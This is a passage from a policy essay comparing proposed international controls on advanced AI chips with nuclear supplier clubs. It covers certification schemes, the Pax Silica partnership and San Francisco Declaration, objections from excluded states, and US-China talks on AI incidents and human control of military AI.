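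India and Pakistan had mostly started their own programmes before suppliers denied them technology. China had started its own too, and the Dutch government fears that the MATCH Act would speed it up. China can also retaliate, as it did when it restricted minerals.

Private companies may be unable to obey both American and Chinese law. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, notes that China warned in May 2025 that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could violate its law against foreign sanctions. A Malaysian data centre that turned away Chinese customers to follow the new American rules could face penalties in China if Beijing applied its law as broadly to compliance with those rules. The nuclear clubs did not put firms in this position, because no state punished a company for refusing to sell enrichment equipment to Pakistan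 or Libya.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A government would qualify by adopting and enforcing agreed minimum standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

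Unusually, certification could itself require a country to pass these bans into law. Normally, governments that want to punish a rule-breaker have to organise themselves, and each is tempted to leave the burden to the others. Under these laws, the penalties would apply automatically unless governments organised to avoid imposing them. A similar arrangement could have helped the NSG's members during China's reactor sales to Pakistan, when some of them doubted that objecting was worth the trouble.

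The pressure to join would grow with the number of certified countries. If a country sends 20% of its exports to certified states and a tenth of those goods involve AI, the import ban would threaten 2% of its exports. If certified states took 80%, it would threaten 8%. Trager and colleagues think a small group may have to start the scheme, in which case most of the early pressure would have to come from refusing chips.

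They try to avoid the complaint that a few suppliers write the rules. Their organisation's board would include states that do not build the most advanced models, along with technical experts and civil society groups. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff to do it themselves. National regulators would deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

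Customs officers can identify a centrifuge tube, but they would have trouble telling whether an engineer in an uncertified country had used AI to design a pump. The proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence services. India's separation plan similarly left out military facilities, and imported uranium for the civil reactors could free Indian uranium for weapons. A certified country could likewise use imported chips in civilian data centres and move its own chips to military work.

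### An agency, a treaty and a partnership

Belfield compares several institutions, three of them international. An International AI Agency would play the role of the IAEA, first agreeing safety standards and later checking whether countries followed them. A treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would stop its members from exporting large quantities of the best chips to countries the agency had not found compliant. The third is a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that would carry out the largest training runs together.

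The treaty copies the NPT's link between exports and safeguards. Belfield expects states to join partly for access to chips and partly to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract developers by regulating them lightly. A country cut off for failing to comply could buy chips again once it corrected its conduct.

He raises three objections himself. Refusing chips gives people a reason to smuggle them or build their own. The treaty would divide states that are allowed to have a powerful technology from those that are not, as the NPT does. It could also seem hostile to China, which he thinks would probably stay out of the agency. He answers that American controls already create these problems, while a treaty would at least offer excluded countries a way back in.

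Later events have weakened the first answer most. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own supply. The alleged Megaspeed shipments and DeepSeek's plans for Huawei chips have since cast doubt on both judgements, though neither has been disproved. The offer to let China back in would also have to be credible, because China would have little reason to open its data centres to inspectors if it expected Washington to refuse certification whatever they found.

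### Critics of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The critics it cites object that AI is a general-purpose technology spread through the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that software is hard to detect. They add that governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

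Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but it doesn't support copying a club. Her sample also probably leans towards people who favour the comparison, since she included only works that used nuclear cases to make recommendations about AI.

The critics' partial answer to the problem of detecting software is to control the chips. Several of the proposals she reviews do this, including Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and restrict chips to countries that stay out. But Sastry and colleagues, also in her review, acknowledge a gap in this approach. Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can use the model without owning many chips. Controls on uranium face no real equivalent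 of this problem.

The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control, suggests a political objection to a supplier club for AI. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop further spread. They expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers reach a similar understanding. China would have no more reason to accept a club whose main purpose is to keep the United States ahead than the Soviet Union had to accept the Baruch Plan.

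### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to an AI supplier club is Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Its first members, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel, signed a founding declaration in December 2025. The State Department said then that the partnership was not meant to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). By June 2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

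On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration. Besides the United States and Britain, the signatories were three Middle Eastern states (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and five from Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia). They called the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". Five proposed working groups would deal with:

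- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI.

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no control list. The signatories describe sensitive technologies as goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. Licensing officers could not test a shipment against that description, and they might disagree about whether it covered an H200.

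| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled items | Lists with technical thresholds | A general description |
| Condition for buyers | Full-scope safeguards for trigger list items | None |
| Members report refusals to one another | Yes | No commitment |
| Members consult before undercutting a refusal | Yes | No commitment |
| Shared work on enforcement | Meetings and information exchange | A general promise to cooperate |

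The signatories of Pax Silica could still develop it into a club. Its working groups have barely begun, and the Zangger Committee spent its first years working out what "especially designed or prepared" meant. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. Bean lists the usual criticisms of Pax Silica: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. The first criticism carries little weight because every supplier club is non-binding. The lack of focus is a more serious problem, because a club cannot deny exports until its members agree on what it covers.

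The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign, so the declaration lacks two of the five places Belfield names as essential to the chip supply chain. They may not have refused, because the meeting was a retreat for "founders" and the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica only in June, as IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports. The Dutch minister who announced the decision to join was in Washington partly to lobby against the MATCH Act. Without the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, a common list would bind few of the companies that matter most.

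Singapore signed the declaration on 15 November. The next day the United States announced that companies would need licences to send advanced chips there. The declaration did not entitle Singapore to be consulted first. The same rule gave the United Arab Emirates, another signatory, much easier terms, so signing did not determine how the United States treated a partner. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details and seeking "trusted access" for local companies, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

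India, long a target of the clubs' rules, also signed Pax Silica. Like Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it joined mainly as a buyer. Admitting buyers partly addresses the old complaint that suppliers write the rules alone, but it also makes Pax Silica less like a supplier club.

### The outsiders' case

China objects to the arrangement as a whole. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said the day after the signing that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines.

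In South-East Asia the complaint is more practical. Okun and Viterale write that governments there have long asked Washington and Beijing not to make them choose sides. Greg Poling, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the pair that a company wanting high-end American chips now "can't have Chinese customers, period". He overstates the November rule, which allows a data centre to serve Chinese companies up to a limit without a licence. But he expects the burden to grow, and Congress is considering several more chip bills.

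Another complaint concerns the exemption for companies with American headquarters. Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, said that two companies in one building could face "quite different rules", according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Digital Realty, an American operator, told the newspaper that it might benefit. Singtel, a Singaporean operator, expected little effect because its AI computing service has only local customers. The commercial harm may therefore be modest, but a Singaporean company that follows every rule still has to apply for permission that an American company in the same building does not need.

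The outsiders' legal case is weaker than it was for nuclear goods, because no treaty makes a promise about AI chips comparable to the NPT's promise on peaceful nuclear technology. But their fairness case is stronger in one way. A state that was refused a reactor because it lacked full-scope safeguards knew how to qualify, while a Chinese company can do nothing to qualify for the best chips, because the strictest American rules depend on where a company is headquartered.

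China has turned to other forums. Besides its resolutions at the UN, its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely seat. Such a body could give excluded countries a voice on AI policy, but it could not soon give them the chips they lack. Chinese companies themselves still rent much of their computing power abroad.

### Talks between the United States and China

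The United States and China have discussed AI safety separately from their chip dispute. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Four days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

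By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides relied on direct contact between senior officials. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that they also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced models and managing misuse.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Neither has said which operations count as major. Bessent stressed that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

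Even so, the agreement has some value. The Hague Code of Conduct also has no way to check what states declare, but its members' launch notices still make misunderstandings less likely. An incident channel could do the same for AI, though it would not restrict who may buy chips.

### Matching designs to objections

No design resolves all the objections, partly because some of the remedies conflict. Giving only a few governments a vote can help a club move faster but can also make it seem less fair.

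| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| American rules with pressure on allies | Consensus is slow and one member can block it | Allies and buyers have no say |
| A club of the main chip-making states | The United States decides alone | Buyers have no say, and members disagree about China |
| Certification of countries | Buyers have no seat and no way to qualify | Officials cannot easily trace AI in imported goods |
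| Secure Chips Agreement with an agency | Refused countries have no way back in | China would probably stay out |
| Talks between the United States and China | The main rival takes no part | They leave the chip dispute alone and have no means of checking |

Smuggling is a problem for every design that restricts chips, so a register of chips and random audits would help whichever one governments chose. Governments could also combine parts of different designs. For example, the chip-making states could adopt a short common list and publish a condition that any country could meet, such as opening its largest data centres to inspection. Buyers could then qualify before a world organisation existed. The United States would have to accept that a country it distrusted might meet the condition.

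Unlike all of these chip clubs, the NSG included the main rival, the Soviet Union, from the start. Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and an AI club directed at China would lack that kind of shared interest. An agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models from terrorists or criminals would be closer to the nuclear precedent, and their planned talks on misuse might lead to one. Neither government is known to have proposed jointly denying AI technology to third parties.
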